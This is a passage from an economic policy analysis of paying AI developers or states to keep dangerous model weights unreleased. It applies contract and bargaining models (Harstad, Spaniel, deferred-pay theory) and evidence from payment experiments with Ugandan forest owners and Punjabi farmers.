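Late payment is cheap only if the holdout is patient. If the payer discounts at 5 percent and the holdout at 10 percent, the year-end payment costs the payer about $25 million more than the flow would, in the payer's own present value. A start-up short of cash might discount at 40 percent. The payer would then have to promise it $1,242 million at year end, and the extra cost of paying late would be about $233 million. Ray notes the same tension. Paying an impatient party early is more efficient, but paying it late helps deter cheating, and it is unclear in general which consideration outweighs the other.

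Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp (2021) worked out in *Only Time Will Tell* how long a payer should defer pay to learn what the recipient did. The recipient takes one hidden action at the start, good or bad, and evidence about it arrives over time. In the 2019 version of the paper, the payer can commit to any contract, and a risk-neutral recipient gets money only if the record is the best possible one for that date. The longer the payer waits, the stronger the evidence from a good record, so a smaller reward is enough to make good conduct worthwhile. But the recipient is less patient than the payer, so delayed pay loses value faster for the recipient. The payer should stop waiting when the proportional growth rate of information has fallen to the difference between the recipient's and the payer's discount rates.

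Waiting to pay gives the payer time to detect secret misconduct, but it doesn't help detect open publication. A developer could secretly pass a copy to a partner, or guard the file so badly that somebody steals it, and the payer might find out only months later. Suppose careless handling leads to an average of one more detected leak a year than careful handling. The information in a clean record after t years is then 1 − e^(−t), which grows quickly at first and then levels off. The best time to pay is after about three years if the holdout's discount rate is 5 percentage points above the payer's, and after about 16 months if it is 35 points above.

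By the third year, the model in the example would be worth only $16 million to its owner. A payer that wanted to check for leaks would therefore have to withhold some money long after the danger of open publication had passed.

These dates apply to a recipient who would accept the job for less than the reward needed to keep it honest. A recipient with better alternatives needs a larger total to sign. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the payer should pay such a recipient sooner, because a large reward can motivate good conduct even when there is less evidence of it. A holdout that could get $1 billion for publishing has a good alternative. In this case the best contract may also split the money between two dates, with an early payment that mainly persuades the recipient to sign and a late one that rewards a clean record. If the recipient is risk-neutral, the contract never needs a third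 date.

Making deferral compulsory can backfire. *Regulating deferred incentive pay* found that forcing banks to delay bonuses can make staff either more or less diligent, depending on how much the job also involves winning new business. A law requiring a restraint fund to pay late might have similarly mixed effects on a developer's security.

### When the payer might not pay

The holdout is still waiting for money that may never come. Suppose the payer defaults at a rate of 20 percent a year, which gives about an 18 percent chance of default within a year. The holdout keeps its weights and publishes them as soon as it learns that the payer has stopped paying.

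The continuous flow of payments doesn't have to rise. If the payer stops after six months, the holdout has been paid for those months and still has a model worth $500 million. The remaining payments and the eventual release would also have been worth $500 million, so the holdout loses nothing and needs no compensation for the risk that the payer stops.

A holdout waiting for a year-end payment can lose a great deal, because by the time of a default its model has aged and it has received nothing. The payment it needs follows from these steps:

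- Publishing after a default brings in G(t) at whatever time t the default occurs. Averaged over the possible dates, with the chance of default and the discount rate taken into account, this is worth about $97 million today.
- The remaining $903 million of the original $1 billion must come from the case in which the payer does not default.
- A dollar due at the end of the year is worth e^(−0.3), or about 74 cents, today, because the holdout discounts it at 10 percent and faces a 20 percent default rate. The holdout therefore needs $1,219 million at that point.
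- Its model will supply $250 million of this, which leaves about $969 million for the payer.

The risk of default raises the year-end payment by 13 percent. The quarterly payments rise by less than 3 percent, to about $327 million, $231 million, $163 million and $116 million, because the holdout never waits long for any of them. If the payer could hide its default until the money was due, the year-end payment would reach about $1,045 million.

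This surcharge compensates the holdout but doesn't help keep the weights closed. If the payer defaults, the model is still released early under any of these schedules.

A payer can also default by choice. After the year ends, it has a reason to pay the $855 million only if it wants something else from the holdout, such as another year. Suppose the harm from release started at $3 billion and has fallen at the yearly pace in Gan's model of a research pause, to 36 percent of that, or about $1.08 billion. If the payer settles its debt, the best it can then do is buy permanent restraint for another $250 million in present value. That would be worth $830 million more to it than a release, which is less than the $855 million it owes, so it would rather default and accept the release. If the holdout asks for $969 million to allow for the risk of default, the payer has even more reason to default.

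A payer on the quarterly schedule would owe only $113 million at the same point, and would pay it to protect the same $830 million. A payer that faced a lasting harm of $3 billion would pay even the year-end sum if that secured further restraint. Late payment therefore gives the holdout a stronger reason to comply, but it also makes the holdout depend on a payer who has less reason to pay as the model ages and becomes less dangerous.

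### Whether reputation keeps the payer honest

The usual reply is that a payer that cheats one holdout will lose the trust of all the others. Ray considers this for an employer whose profit has fallen to zero under the permanent terms. If replacing the worker costs nothing, the employer will do so, and its promise of better terms later is not credible. The promise becomes credible if replacement is expensive or if future workers can see how the employer treated earlier ones.

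A payer can't replace a holdout, because dropping one means that the model gets released. That should give the payer a reason to honor the contract for as long as it fears release. After that, whether it keeps paying depends on whether other developers would notice a default. They would have to know that the contract existed, which a confidential deal would prevent, and which side broke it. A payer that wanted to avoid an $855 million bill could claim that a suspicious leak, or a smaller model the company had published in the meantime, was a breach. Ray expects that outsiders who see events imperfectly will have to judge from a pattern of cases. With only a handful of capable developers in the world, a pattern would take years to appear.

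Even a payer with a ruined reputation could still pay the cheated developer not to release its next model. The developer won't agree to wait a year for payment again, but it can accept weekly payments, which require almost no trust. In the example, weekly payments have the same present value to the holdout as the year-end payment, and they cost slightly less to a payer more patient than the holdout. The payer has therefore saved $855 million by cheating, but must now pay promptly and lose the margin that late payment gave it against sudden jumps in the release gain. That loss matters to a payer worried about such jumps, but it is probably worth less than $855 million.

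The payer's temptation to default also grows with the number of developers it pays. Arvan and Esfahani (1993), in *Why Explicit Performance Bonds Are Absent from Employment Contracts*, studied firms that take deposits from their workers and can't commit to a level of employment. They found that a firm's gain from cheating grows without limit as it takes on more workers, while its lifetime gain from honesty is bounded. Five developers awaiting year-end payments of $855 million each would be owed nearly $4.3 billion. If their models are equally capable, restraint by all five prevents the same harm as restraint by one would if it were the only developer that might release its weights. Each extra contract therefore adds to what the payer owes but not to the harm it prevents by paying.

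Reputation would matter more if the payer were a government that also had to reassure bondholders, contractors and allies, as long as they saw a default as a broken promise rather than a quarrel with a foreign AI company. Reputation might well be enough for a holdout to accept payment a few weeks or a quarter in arrears. A holdout asked to wait a full year for most of its money would have good reason to want a third party to hold it.

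## Why the payer may hold back

A payer can avoid owing a large debt by not signing a contract. As long as the developer or state keeps its weights closed in the hope of a deal, the payer gets what it wants for free.

A payer has no use for the weights and only wants them to stay unreleased, so it would rather pay next year than this year, provided nobody releases them in the meantime. Someone who wants a car, by contrast, has a reason to buy now, because each month of delay is a month without it. The economist Bård Harstad (2013), in *The Market for Conservation and Other Hostages*, calls anything that a buyer only wants preserved a conservation good. His main example is a tropical forest that its owner could log and foreigners want left standing. Another is a population of bottlenose dolphins in the Solomon Islands, which villagers agreed to protect for 2.4 million Solomon Islands dollars.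 Little of the money arrived, and the villagers killed as many as 900 dolphins in retaliation.

### The waiting game

Harstad's game has one buyer and one owner. In each period, the buyer decides whether to buy the good. If it doesn't, the owner decides whether to consume the good or leave it alone. The game continues until the buyer buys the good or the owner consumes it.

| What happens | Buyer's payoff | Owner's payoff |
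|---|---|---|
| The buyer buys | D − P | P |
| The buyer doesn't buy, and the owner consumes | −E | C |
| Neither acts | 0, and the game continues | 0, and the game continues |

The symbols have these meanings:

- P is the price.
- C is what the owner gains by consuming the good. For model weights, consuming means publishing, and C is the release gain.
- E is what the buyer loses if the owner consumes.
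- D is what the buyer gains from owning the good, compared with having the owner preserve it. It can be negative, for instance if a foreign buyer of a forest has to pay for guards.
- δ is the value today of a dollar due next period.
- b is the probability that the buyer buys in a given period.
- c is the probability that the owner consumes in a given period if the buyer has not bought.

A conservation good is one for which D < C < D + E. The buyer would not pay the owner's minimum price just to have the good, but would pay that price to stop the owner from consuming it.

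Suppose C = 1, P = 2, D = 0, E = 4 and δ = 0.9. If the game lasted one period, the owner would certainly consume an unsold good, so the buyer would certainly pay 2 to avoid losing 4.

That certainty disappears when there is no final period. Harstad looks for a stationary equilibrium, in which each side follows the same strategy in every period and neither could do better by changing it. In such an equilibrium, the buyer can't be certain to buy. If it were, the owner would always wait, because a sale next period is worth 1.8 today and consuming is worth only 1. The buyer could then safely skip a period. The owner can't be certain to consume either, because the buyer would then buy at once, and an owner who expected that would wait for the sale.

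Never acting doesn't work for the buyer or the owner either. If the buyer never paid, the owner would consume, and the buyer would wish it had paid. If the owner never consumed, the buyer would never pay, and the owner would have no reason to keep waiting.

What remains is an equilibrium in which both sides act with some probability. Harstad's Proposition 1(iii) gives those probabilities for any price between C/δ and D + E:

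b = [C/(P − C)] × [(1 − δ)/δ]

c = (1 − δ)(P − D)/[E − δ(P − D)]

In the example, b is about 11 percent and c about 9 percent, which makes each side indifferent between acting and waiting. An owner that waits one period has an 11 percent chance of selling for 2 and can otherwise still consume for 1. On average, this is worth 1.11 next period, or 1 today, the same as consuming now. A buyer that waits has a 9 percent chance of losing 4 and otherwise pays 2 a period later. Its expected cost is 2 in today's money, the same as buying now.

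The game has about a 19 percent chance of ending in any given period. The buyer eventually saves the good about 58 percent of the time and the owner consumes it the other 42 percent, although both would have been better off with an early sale at a slightly lower price.

The buyer gains nothing by holding back, since its expected cost is 2, the same as buying immediately. The owner expects only 1.11 instead of 2.

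The result doesn't require governments to decide at random. For a good that the owner can consume gradually, b and c can be the fractions bought and consumed each period, so that 58 percent of a forest would survive. Harstad's 2011 version of *The Market for Conservation and Other Hostages* also includes an owner whose gain from logging varies from period to period. The owner follows a fixed rule, but its behaviour looks random to a buyer who can't observe the gain. Similarly, a payer wouldn't know when Moonshot's investors might press for a release, and Moonshot couldn't know when a budget committee would approve the money.

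### Expensive goods and dangerous models

A higher price makes the good less likely to survive. The owner has more reason to wait for a sale, so a smaller chance of one is enough to keep it indifferent between waiting and not waiting. The buyer has less reason to buy and will consider it only if the danger of losing the good is greater.

| Price | Chance of purchase per period | Chance of consumption per period, if unsold | Good eventually saved |
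|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 56% | 4% | 97% |
| 2 | 11% | 9% | 58% |
| 3 | 6% | 23% | 20% |

If the two sides bargain over the price, a greater potential harm lowers the chance of saving the good. In the example, a price of 2 gives the owner a third of the gains from trade. If E doubles to 8 and the owner still gets a third, the price rises to 3.33 and the chance falls to 43 percent. A payer might therefore be less likely to secure a very dangerous model than a moderately dangerous one, because the holdout would ask for more.

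The pace of the game depends on the discount rate. In Harstad's continuous-time version, the buyer buys at a rate of r × C/(P − C), where r is the yearly discount rate. If r is 10 percent and the prices are the same, both the buyer's rate of buying and the owner's rate of consuming are 10 percent a year. The game could easily take five years.

With model weights, both sides would act much sooner. Suppose C starts at $1 billion and halves every six months, the price stays at twice C, and a release would cost the payer $4 billion whenever it happened. The same reasoning applies with r + d in place of r, where d is the rate at which C decays. At the start, the payer buys and the holdout publishes at a rate of about 12 percent a month each. Because the price falls with C, the payer has another reason to delay buying.

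The holdout's expected gain from a possible purchase is b × (P − C), which equals (r + d) × C. This is also the minimum flow payment that would keep a holdout from publishing. In Harstad's equilibrium, the holdout receives the same compensation for waiting, but as a chance of being bought out instead of a regular payment.

### Buying or renting restraint

A payer that makes regular payments is renting the developer's or state's restraint. Harstad's rental game is like the sales game, except that the buyer pays p for one period of conservation and then decides whether to pay again. If the buyer skips a period, the owner may consume the good.

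At a rent of 0.2, which would cost 2 in present value if paid forever, the buyer rents in about 56 percent of periods. In an unrented period the owner has a 9 percent chance of consuming the good, so the overall risk of losing it is about 4 percent a period. After ten periods the good survives in 66 percent of cases, slightly more than the 63 percent under the sales market. But a sale can end the risk permanently, while under renting it continues every period. Only about 13 percent of rented goods survive 50 periods, and eventually the owner consumes them all.

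A very low rent avoids this. In the example, the owner needs at least 0.1 a period to prefer renting to consuming. If the rent is between 0.1 and 0.111, the owner earns so little from the arrangement that it would consume the good as soon as the buyer missed a payment. The buyer therefore pays in every period, and the good always survives. At 0.2, the owner would rather wait for the next payment than consume the good, and the buyer can take advantage of that by holding back payment.

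Paying a holdout somewhat more than its estimated minimum insures against a mistake in the estimate, but it also makes the holdout more tolerant of missed payments, which gives the payer more reason to miss them. A payer that had arranged automatic payments would not have this problem.

An owner with any bargaining power is unlikely to accept the bare minimum. If it can bargain for a third of the gains each time, and consumes when talks fail, the rent in the example rises to 0.33. The buyer then rents in only a third of periods, and in the others the owner consumes with a probability of one third, so the risk of loss is 22 percent a period.

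The one advantage of renting is that the owner has a reason to look after the good. A buyer of a foreign forest has to keep out illegal loggers and may worry that the government will take the land back. Harstad includes both in −D. Once the two sides are negotiating, they prefer a one-period rental to a sale if −D is greater than both zero and (δP − C)/(1 − δ). In the example, the threshold is 8, twice what the good is worth to the buyer, so renting for a single period makes no sense if a sale is possible. Longer leases do better because the owner has fewer chances to consume. With a ten-year lease and a discount rate of 10 percent, the threshold falls to about 0.58.

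The published summaries give different conditions for leasing to be better than buying. In the 2013 abstract, leasing is better if and only if the conservation value is low, the consumption value is high and the buyer's protection cost is large. Harstad (2016), in the journal version of *The market for conservation and other hostages*, mentions only the last two conditions. Both versions conclude that buyers will tend to own what they conserve at home and rent what they conserve abroad.

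A payer can hardly buy restraint over model weights outright, because a purchaser of weights gets only a copy. To control whether the weights are released, the payer would have to buy the whole company. The US government could conceivably buy an American developer, but it could not buy Moonshot without Beijing's consent, so paying over time is the realistic choice.

### Making release more attractive

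Harstad's owner expects a payoff of C/δ at the start of the game, whatever the price. In the example, raising C by 1 gains the owner 1.11, compared with 1 if there were no buyer. The owner of a forest therefore has a stronger incentive to build logging roads or seek customers for its timber than it would have without a buyer, even if it would prefer never to cut down a tree. A higher C also makes waiting less attractive to the owner, so the buyer has to buy with a higher probability.

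A developer could do much the same by arranging for cloud companies to host its published model, or by adapting the model to widely available chips. Both are ordinary steps before a release, so a payer would have trouble telling whether the developer had taken them to serve customers or to improve its bargaining position.

The owner gains nothing by raising E, because the price may go up but the buyer becomes less likely to pay it, and the two effects cancel out. By this reasoning, a developer has no reason to make its model more dangerous to attract an offer. It also has little reason to build a business that depends on keeping the model closed. Harstad points out that an owner who invested in ecotourism would expect less from the buyer, because the owner's threat to log would be weaker.

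Attempts to make consumption less profitable have mixed effects. If the price is fixed, a boycott of tropical timber lowers C and makes the buyer less likely to buy, which leaves the owner worse off and the buyer no better off. If they bargain over the price, the buyer benefits somewhat. In the example, reducing C by 0.1 saves the buyer about 0.07 and costs the owner about 0.11. A government that discouraged cloud companies from hosting published Chinese models should expect some of the same effect on any deal it was negotiating.

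### Several payers

Many governments would benefit if a dangerous model stayed closed, but each would prefer that another pay. Harstad adds several identical buyers to the continuous-time game, and each loses the full amount if the owner consumes. The chance that some buyer will come forward doesn't change, but the owner consumes faster. Because each buyer hopes another will pay, it considers paying only when the risk of consumption is higher than it would need to be for a single buyer.

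With the example's prices and a discount rate of 10 percent a year, an owner facing a single buyer consumes at a rate of 10 percent a year, and the good has a 50 percent chance of eventually being saved. That chance is lower than the earlier 58 percent because the buyer no longer moves first in each period. With two buyers, the owner consumes at a rate of 15 percent a year and the chance of saving the good falls to 40 percent. With ten buyers, the rate is 19 percent and the chance is 34 percent.

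The result is even worse if the buyers share a fixed total harm. If four equal countries would together lose 4 from a release that brings the owner 1, each loses 1, so no country alone could offer a price that left both it and the owner better off.

Harstad thinks the arrangement in which every buyer might pay is unstable. If one buyer becomes slightly more willing to pay, the others do best to stop, leaving it as the only active buyer. In the rental market, this is the buyer with the most to lose. This matters for a payer such as the United States, because its allies might reasonably conclude that they could let it pay alone.

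The obvious remedy is a joint fund, which the 2011 version partly supports. Buyers do better by acting together than by leaving the purchase to a single country when the price is fixed, but they do worse when the owner can set the price, because the owner then charges the coalition for everything its members would collectively lose. A fund that publicized how much its members feared a release might mainly raise the price.

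Another remedy in the 2011 version is to give a private benefit, such as the right to run tourism in the forest, to whichever buyer pays. This is worthwhile if the benefit exceeds the total cost to the other buyers divided by the number of buyers. With ten countries, a benefit worth 2 would justify a total cost to the others of less than 20. For a closed AI model, the government that paid could get early or cheaper hosted access. Other governments might resent this, but the offer could persuade one government to pay instead of waiting.

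### How far the waiting game depends on its assumptions

Harstad's game also has equilibria that always save the good. In one of them, the buyer buys in periods 1, 8, 15 and so on, and the owner consumes in any of those periods if the buyer fails to buy. In the example, a sale seven periods away is worth 0.96 to the owner today, slightly less than the 1 from consuming. The buyer therefore buys in period 1, because the owner would otherwise consume. If the owner had let period 1 pass without a sale or consuming, the next sale would be six periods away and worth 1.06, so the owner would wait for it.

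Harstad objects that both sides would want to move the deadline if the buyer missed it. The owner could consume and get 1, or treat the next period as the new deadline and expect a sale worth 1.8. The buyer would also prefer a new deadline to losing 4. Harstad shows that if the two can renegotiate like this, they must return to the waiting game after at most two periods.

This objection is weaker for a developer that has promised its customers a release date, as Moonshot did for K3's weights. Moving the date would hurt a company with cloud partners and users waiting, at least somewhat, so a payer might take the deadline seriously. But every developer that postpones a release for other reasons makes deadlines in general a little less believable.

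The delay also depends on the buyer being free not to negotiate. Harstad concedes that the parties would otherwise agree immediately. In the 2011 version, the owner names the price, and there is an equilibrium in which the buyer never buys and the owner always consumes. But if the buyer has any bargaining power, the price falls to its minimum and the buyer buys for certain. The delay returns if starting talks is costly, if there are several buyers, or if the owner responds to failed talks by consuming.

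At least the first two of these are plausible for AI. A US president who opened talks about paying a Chinese company would face objections at home before paying anything, and could easily prefer to ignore a demand. Harstad also leaves out reputation and private information, which would both affect a real negotiation.

### Why continuing payments can work for nuclear programmes

Payments to a state that could build nuclear weapons raise the same commitment problem. The political scientist William Spaniel set out in 2009 to show that such deals must fail, but found that in theory they can last, according to the acknowledgments in Spaniel's book *Bargaining over the Bomb*.

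*The Theory of Butter-for-Bombs Agreements* (Spaniel 2019) models a rising state that can pay to build weapons and a rival that can offer it concessions in every period. The rising state doesn't build and gets no concessions if the rival can credibly threaten a preventive war, or if building costs too much to be worthwhile. Otherwise, the rival immediately offers concessions that reflect what the weapons programme would be worth, and the rising state accepts.

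A simplified example with invented figures shows why the arrangement lasts. Suppose two states dispute benefits worth $100 million a year. The rising state gets none of them without weapons and would get $50 million a year with them. Building the weapons costs $100 million once, equivalent to $10 million a year at a discount rate of 10 percent, so the rising state will agree not to build them for $40 million a year. The rival then keeps $60 million a year instead of $50 million, because the money that would have gone to weapons is saved. If the rival stopped paying, the rising state would build the weapons and the saving would disappear.

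If weapons cost nothing to build, the rising state would need the full $50 million and the rival would gain nothing by paying. Duck of Minerva's *Explaining Butter for Bombs Agreements* (2012), an account of an early draft, points out an odd consequence: a state that wants concessions benefits when weapons are expensive but still affordable. If they become too cheap, the rival loses interest in a deal.

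Spaniel (2016), in a talk on *Bargaining Over the Bomb*, adds that both sides often benefit when building weapons becomes more expensive. A state can raise this expense itself, as Iran did when it agreed to have a reactor filled with concrete (Spaniel, 2015, *Understanding the Iran Deal*). The 2016 talk gives two reasons why deals still fail. The rival may be unsure what the state can do or has already done. The state may also expect to lose its ability to build and so rush to build first, just as an announced ban on releasing weights leads to a rush to release them.

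Bas and Coe are less optimistic about timing. In their theory, a deal is most likely when a weapons programme is rudimentary or when it seems close to success. The later deal has to be more generous, so a state that expects one will refuse an early offer and keep working. A developer halfway through training a powerful model could reason the same way.

### Which model fits the release of weights

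The two models differ partly in where the benefits of a deal come from. In Spaniel's model, states have money to share because they avoid building an expensive weapon. A developer that has finished training an AI model has already spent the money, and uploading the file costs almost nothing. If avoiding those costs were the only benefit of a deal, nobody would have a reason to pay for restraint.

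Harstad's buyer has a different reason to pay, because it loses more from consumption than the owner gains. If a release would bring the holdout $1 billion and cost the payer $3 billion, preventing it leaves $2 billion for them to share, even if uploading is free. A deal is therefore still possible when release is cheap, but an unpaid holdout has no construction cost to deter it from releasing the weights.

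The two models also differ in what the recipient does when a payment fails to arrive. Spaniel's rising state starts building, so the rival keeps paying, whereas Harstad's owner may wait because it expects a later payment that would leave it better off than consuming. This difference depends largely on the price and who sets it. The rival in Spaniel's model makes the offers and can keep them close to what the rising state would get by building. Harstad's owner usually gets more than the minimum it would accept. When the rent in Harstad's model is close enough to that minimum, the buyer pays in every period, and the two models have similar results.

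Harstad's model is the better guide when the AI model is finished and its weights are on a company's servers. The payer is content with the status quo, the holdout can permanently end it at little cost, and nothing forces the payer to negotiate this month instead of next. Spaniel's model fits better if the developer has not yet trained the AI model, since a deal made then could save the cost of training. It also offers some hope for a payer that can commit to a low, regular payment.

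A company like ByteDance, which would lose hosted business by publishing, is closer to Spaniel's state for which building costs too much.

Neither model covers several holdouts with equally capable AI systems. Harstad considers owners of unrelated forests, and owners of forests so similar that saving any one of them is enough. With weights, a single release can cause all the harm. Suppose that five developers could each gain 1 by publishing first, and that after the first release the payer would lose 4 and the other developers would have nothing to gain from publishing. The payer would lose far more from a release than any one developer would gain. But since any of the five could be first, the payer would have to give each of them at least 1, for a total of at least 5, so it would do better to keep its money and accept the release.

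## Experiments on conditional, early and late payment

Harstad's model assumes that forest owners know exactly what their trees are worth to them and calculate without error. Researchers have also made offers of this kind to real landowners and compared them with neighbours who got no offer. No such experiment with AI developers appears to exist, so the best available tests of how the timing of payment affects restraint are experiments with farmers and laboratory games.

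### Paying Ugandan forest owners not to cut

*Cash for carbon* (Jayachandran, de Laat and colleagues, 2017) reports a trial of conditional payment in 121 villages in western Uganda, where landowners were clearing private forest for crops, timber and charcoal. Public lotteries selected 60 of the villages for payment and left 61 for comparison. A Ugandan charity, the Chimpanzee Sanctuary and Wildlife Conservation Trust, offered owners in the 60 villages about $28 a year for each hectare of forest if they stopped clearing it. The programme ran from 2011 to 2013. Monitors made spot checks, and the charity paid in cash at the end of each year. An owner with the average two hectares could earn $56 a year, about 5 percent of mean household income.

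The researchers followed 1,099 owners and measured tree cover from satellite images. After about a year and a half, tree cover had fallen by 9.1 percent in the comparison villages and by 4.2 percent in the villages with payments. The programme saved about 5.5 hectares of trees per village, though the published standard error implies a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 0.3 to 10.7 hectares. The researchers found no evidence that owners had moved their cutting to land nearby.

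Only 32 percent of the eligible owners signed up, although the contract had no penalty for signing and then cutting trees anyway. Most of the others didn't know about the programme or what it involved, and some feared that the contract was a ploy to take their land. A Chinese developer might be just as suspicious of a contract from a US-backed fund, particularly if it let inspectors near the developer's servers.

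Monitors judged that 88 percent of the enrolled owners had kept their forest as agreed. That rate is good for a forest programme, because an owner who breaks the agreement destroys only one patch of trees, but it would be poor for model weights. If five developers each had an independent 88 percent chance of keeping their word, there would be only about a 53 percent chance that all five did.

The programme's effect also depended on who enrolled. Jayachandran and colleagues calculated that it would have saved no trees if the same share of owners had enrolled but they had been the ones least inclined to cut. A payer that accepted any developer willing to sign would run the same risk, since a company like ByteDance, which already keeps its best models closed, would give up the least by signing.

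### After the payments stopped

*Evaluating the permanence of forest conservation following the end of payments* (2018), a World Bank study, used satellite images from December 2016 to examine the same villages about three years after the programme ended. The study team included several of the original researchers.

| Annual loss of tree cover | Comparison villages | Villages offered payment |
|---|---|---|
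| During the programme | 6.0% | 2.8% |
| After the programme | 8.3% | 7.4% |

After the payments stopped, owners went back to cutting trees at nearly the same rate as their neighbours, but they didn't hurry to cut the ones they had spared. By the end of 2016, the comparison villages had lost 46.6 percent of their 2011 tree cover and the paid villages 37.4 percent. The gap appears to have widened since the payments stopped, though the team could not rule out that it had stayed the same.

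Kemigisha, Babweteera and colleagues (2023), in *Payment for environmental services to reduce deforestation*, reached a similar conclusion from a separate sample of 268 people, some of whom had received payments. Four years after the programme, former recipients no longer cut fewer trees than others, but they had kept their earlier gains. The payments were not randomly assigned, so this study is weaker evidence on its own.

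The programme's value depended heavily on what owners did afterwards. Before the follow-up, Jayachandran and colleagues estimated that the benefit of delaying carbon emissions would be 14.8 times the cost if owners resumed cutting at the normal pace, 2.4 times if they made up for the lost cutting over four years, and only 0.8 times if they did so at once. The owners' actual behaviour was closest to the first case.

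A developer could release all the weights it had withheld as soon as the payments ended. Even after the encouraging result in Uganda, the World Bank team advised that long-term forest conservation programmes should generally keep paying indefinitely.

Payment might also make people less willing to show restraint for free. Vorlaufer, Engel and colleagues (2023), in *Payments for ecosystem services did not crowd out pro-environmental behavior*, looked for this effect in 753 of the Ugandan landowners six years after the last payment. Each owner chose among packages of tree seedlings with different shares of native trees and eucalyptus. Eucalyptus earns money sooner but is worse for soil and groundwater. Owners in the paid villages chose 61 percent native seedlings on average, compared with 58 percent in the comparison villages, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

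This is mildly reassuring about developers that hold something back without payment, as Moonshot did when it limited its October model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. But a company could start charging for its caution as soon as it saw a rival being paid, even if its managers' moral feelings hadn't changed.

### Paying Punjabi farmers partly in advance

The Ugandan owners received all their money in arrears. In *Money (Not) to Burn* (2023), Jack, Jayachandran and colleagues tested whether an advance would work better. Farmers in the Indian state of Punjab burn the stalks left after the rice harvest to clear their fields for wheat, and the smoke drifts as far as New Delhi. Burning has been illegal since 2015, but the authorities enforce the ban weakly.

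The trial covered 1,668 farmers in 171 villages during the 2019 rice season. Farmers in 51 randomly chosen villages got no offer, and each of the other villages was offered one of four contracts. A farmer who had cleared his fields without burning could ask for an inspection, and the research organisation J-PAL paid him within three days if he passed. A farmer who had received an advance could keep it even if he burned his fields.

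| Advance per acre | Payment per acre after inspection | Farmers who complied | Estimated rise in farmers not burning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 800 rupees | 7% | 1 point |
| None | 1,600 rupees | 10% | 4 points |
| 200 rupees | 600 rupees | 18% | 6 points |
| 400 rupees | 400 rupees | 19% | 9 points |

About 18 percent of farmers complied when the contract included an advance and 8.5 percent when it did not, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. Some farmers may have avoided burning without asking for an inspection, so the researchers also estimated burning from satellite images, using a method that was about 82 percent accurate. By that measure, 9 percent of farmers without a contract burned nothing. Contracts with an advance raised this share by 7.7 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval of about 1 to 14 points).

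The contracts without an advance had no detectable effect. The farmers who earned money under them would apparently have left their fields unburned anyway. The satellite evidence that an advance works better than paying everything later (p = 0.07) is less conclusive than the compliance figures, and the trial was too small to rank the four contracts reliably. Still, promising 1,600 rupees afterwards seems to have achieved less than paying 200 in advance and 600 afterwards.

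About 72 percent of farmers signed the contracts that included an advance, but only about a quarter of those who signed went on to pass an inspection, so most of the advance money bought nothing. Even so, these contracts cost about $51 for each additional acre left unburned, and the published version of *Money (Not) to Burn* (2025) puts the cost at $3,600 to $5,400 per life saved. The programme was worthwhile because every unburned acre reduced smoke, whatever the neighbours did. Getting most AI developers to withhold their weights has no such partial value if another developer releases an equally capable model.

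### Why an advance might raise compliance

Jack and colleagues had reason to expect that an advance would make farmers more likely to comply, because farmers might not trust the payer and might not have the cash to comply. In the simplest theory, an advance would make them less likely to comply, because only the remaining payment gives them a reason not to burn.

A farmer who doubts that he will be paid gives less weight to a promise of payment. An advance might reassure him, but it also reduces what he still has to gain. A promise of 400 rupees is worth more to him than one of 800 only if his estimate of the chance of payment more than doubles.

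The survey evidence shows a much smaller change. Among farmers who had signed, 85 percent of those without an advance said they had trusted J-PAL to pay, compared with about 92 percent of those with one. If we use these percentages as rough stand-ins for the farmers' estimates of the chance of payment, the 800-rupee promise was worth about 683 rupees to them, the 600-rupee promise 553 and the 400-rupee promise 369. Greater trust therefore doesn't seem enough to explain why the advances worked. However, the researchers asked about trust months later, when farmers already knew whether they had been paid.

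A shortage of cash is another plausible explanation. The usual alternative to burning the straw was to rent a baler, a machine that bundles it, for about 1,000 rupees an acre. Farmers had to pay for the baler before they received their reward. Baler use rose by about 10 percentage points among farmers offered an advance, enough to account for the whole reduction in burning. But the advance covered less than half the rental, and neither the farmers who were short of cash at the start nor the most distrustful farmers responded more strongly to it than others did. The trial is good evidence that an advance helped, but it does not show why.

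A developer can run short of cash while it waits to be paid, even though it doesn't need to rent a machine to keep its weights closed. About a quarter of the Ugandan owners had cut trees to meet emergencies or large expenses such as hospital bills and school fees. Similarly, a start-up eight months into a contract that pays only at the end of the year might publish its model because it needs to impress investors.

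### Deferred pay and trust in the laboratory

Laboratory experiments give researchers more control over what people are promised and by whom. Huck, Seltzer and Wallace (2004), in *Deferred Compensation and Gift Exchange*, tested Lazear's theory of late pay in a three-period game. In theory, the firm should pay nothing in the first period, when the worker is productive, and pay a wage in the third, when the worker produces nothing. Players acting as workers chose the most profitable level of effort in about 70 percent of cases and responded strongly to wages due in later periods. Some players acting as firms were reluctant to defer pay at first but learned that it worked.

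Workers also worked harder when another person offered them an unusually high wage, but not when a computer made a similar offer. Gratitude may therefore explain part of the response in Punjab, where people visited the farmers and offered them unconditional payments. A company's board can't be relied on to react the same way.

Lazear's theory depends on workers believing they will be paid the late wage. Huck, Seltzer and Wallace (2011), in *Deferred Compensation in Multiperiod Labor Contracts*, therefore compared firms that could commit to a wage schedule with firms that could not. A firm that could not commit would save money by paying nothing in the last period, as would the payer who owes $855 million after a year's restraint.

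People can sometimes overcome this problem by dealing with each other repeatedly. Brown, Falk and Fehr (2004), in *Relational Contracts and the Nature of Market Interactions*, set up a market in which no third party enforced contracts. Most trades began with an offer to one particular partner, and the partners shared the gains equally. If one partner delivered poor work, the other ended the relationship, and fear of this was a powerful incentive to perform well.

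A holdout has less to fear from losing the payer, because the payer can't replace it. *Competition and Relational Contracts* (Brown, Falk and Fehr, 2004) studied a market closer to this case, in which buyers competed for scarce workers. The workers performed just as well, even though a worker who lost one buyer could presumably find another easily.

This is encouraging, but a buyer in these experiments could end the relationship after one bad delivery and lose little. A payer could also end its relationship with a developer after a release, but the release it was paying to prevent would already have happened.

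Equal sharing would also be expensive. In the earlier example, where a release brings the developer $1 billion and costs the payer $3 billion, the payer would have to pay the developer $2 billion, twice the minimum.

### Early money for a developer that doubts the payer

The Ugandan owners were deciding about $56 a year, whereas a developer might be deciding about $1 billion, with lawyers to read the contract and perhaps a government giving instructions. Averages over a thousand landowners are also weak evidence of what one company will do. The finding that seems most likely to apply to developers is that restraint mostly ends when the payments do. The Punjab trial is also evidence that a modest reward may achieve nothing if all of it comes late, although Jack and colleagues think the low payments were part of the problem.

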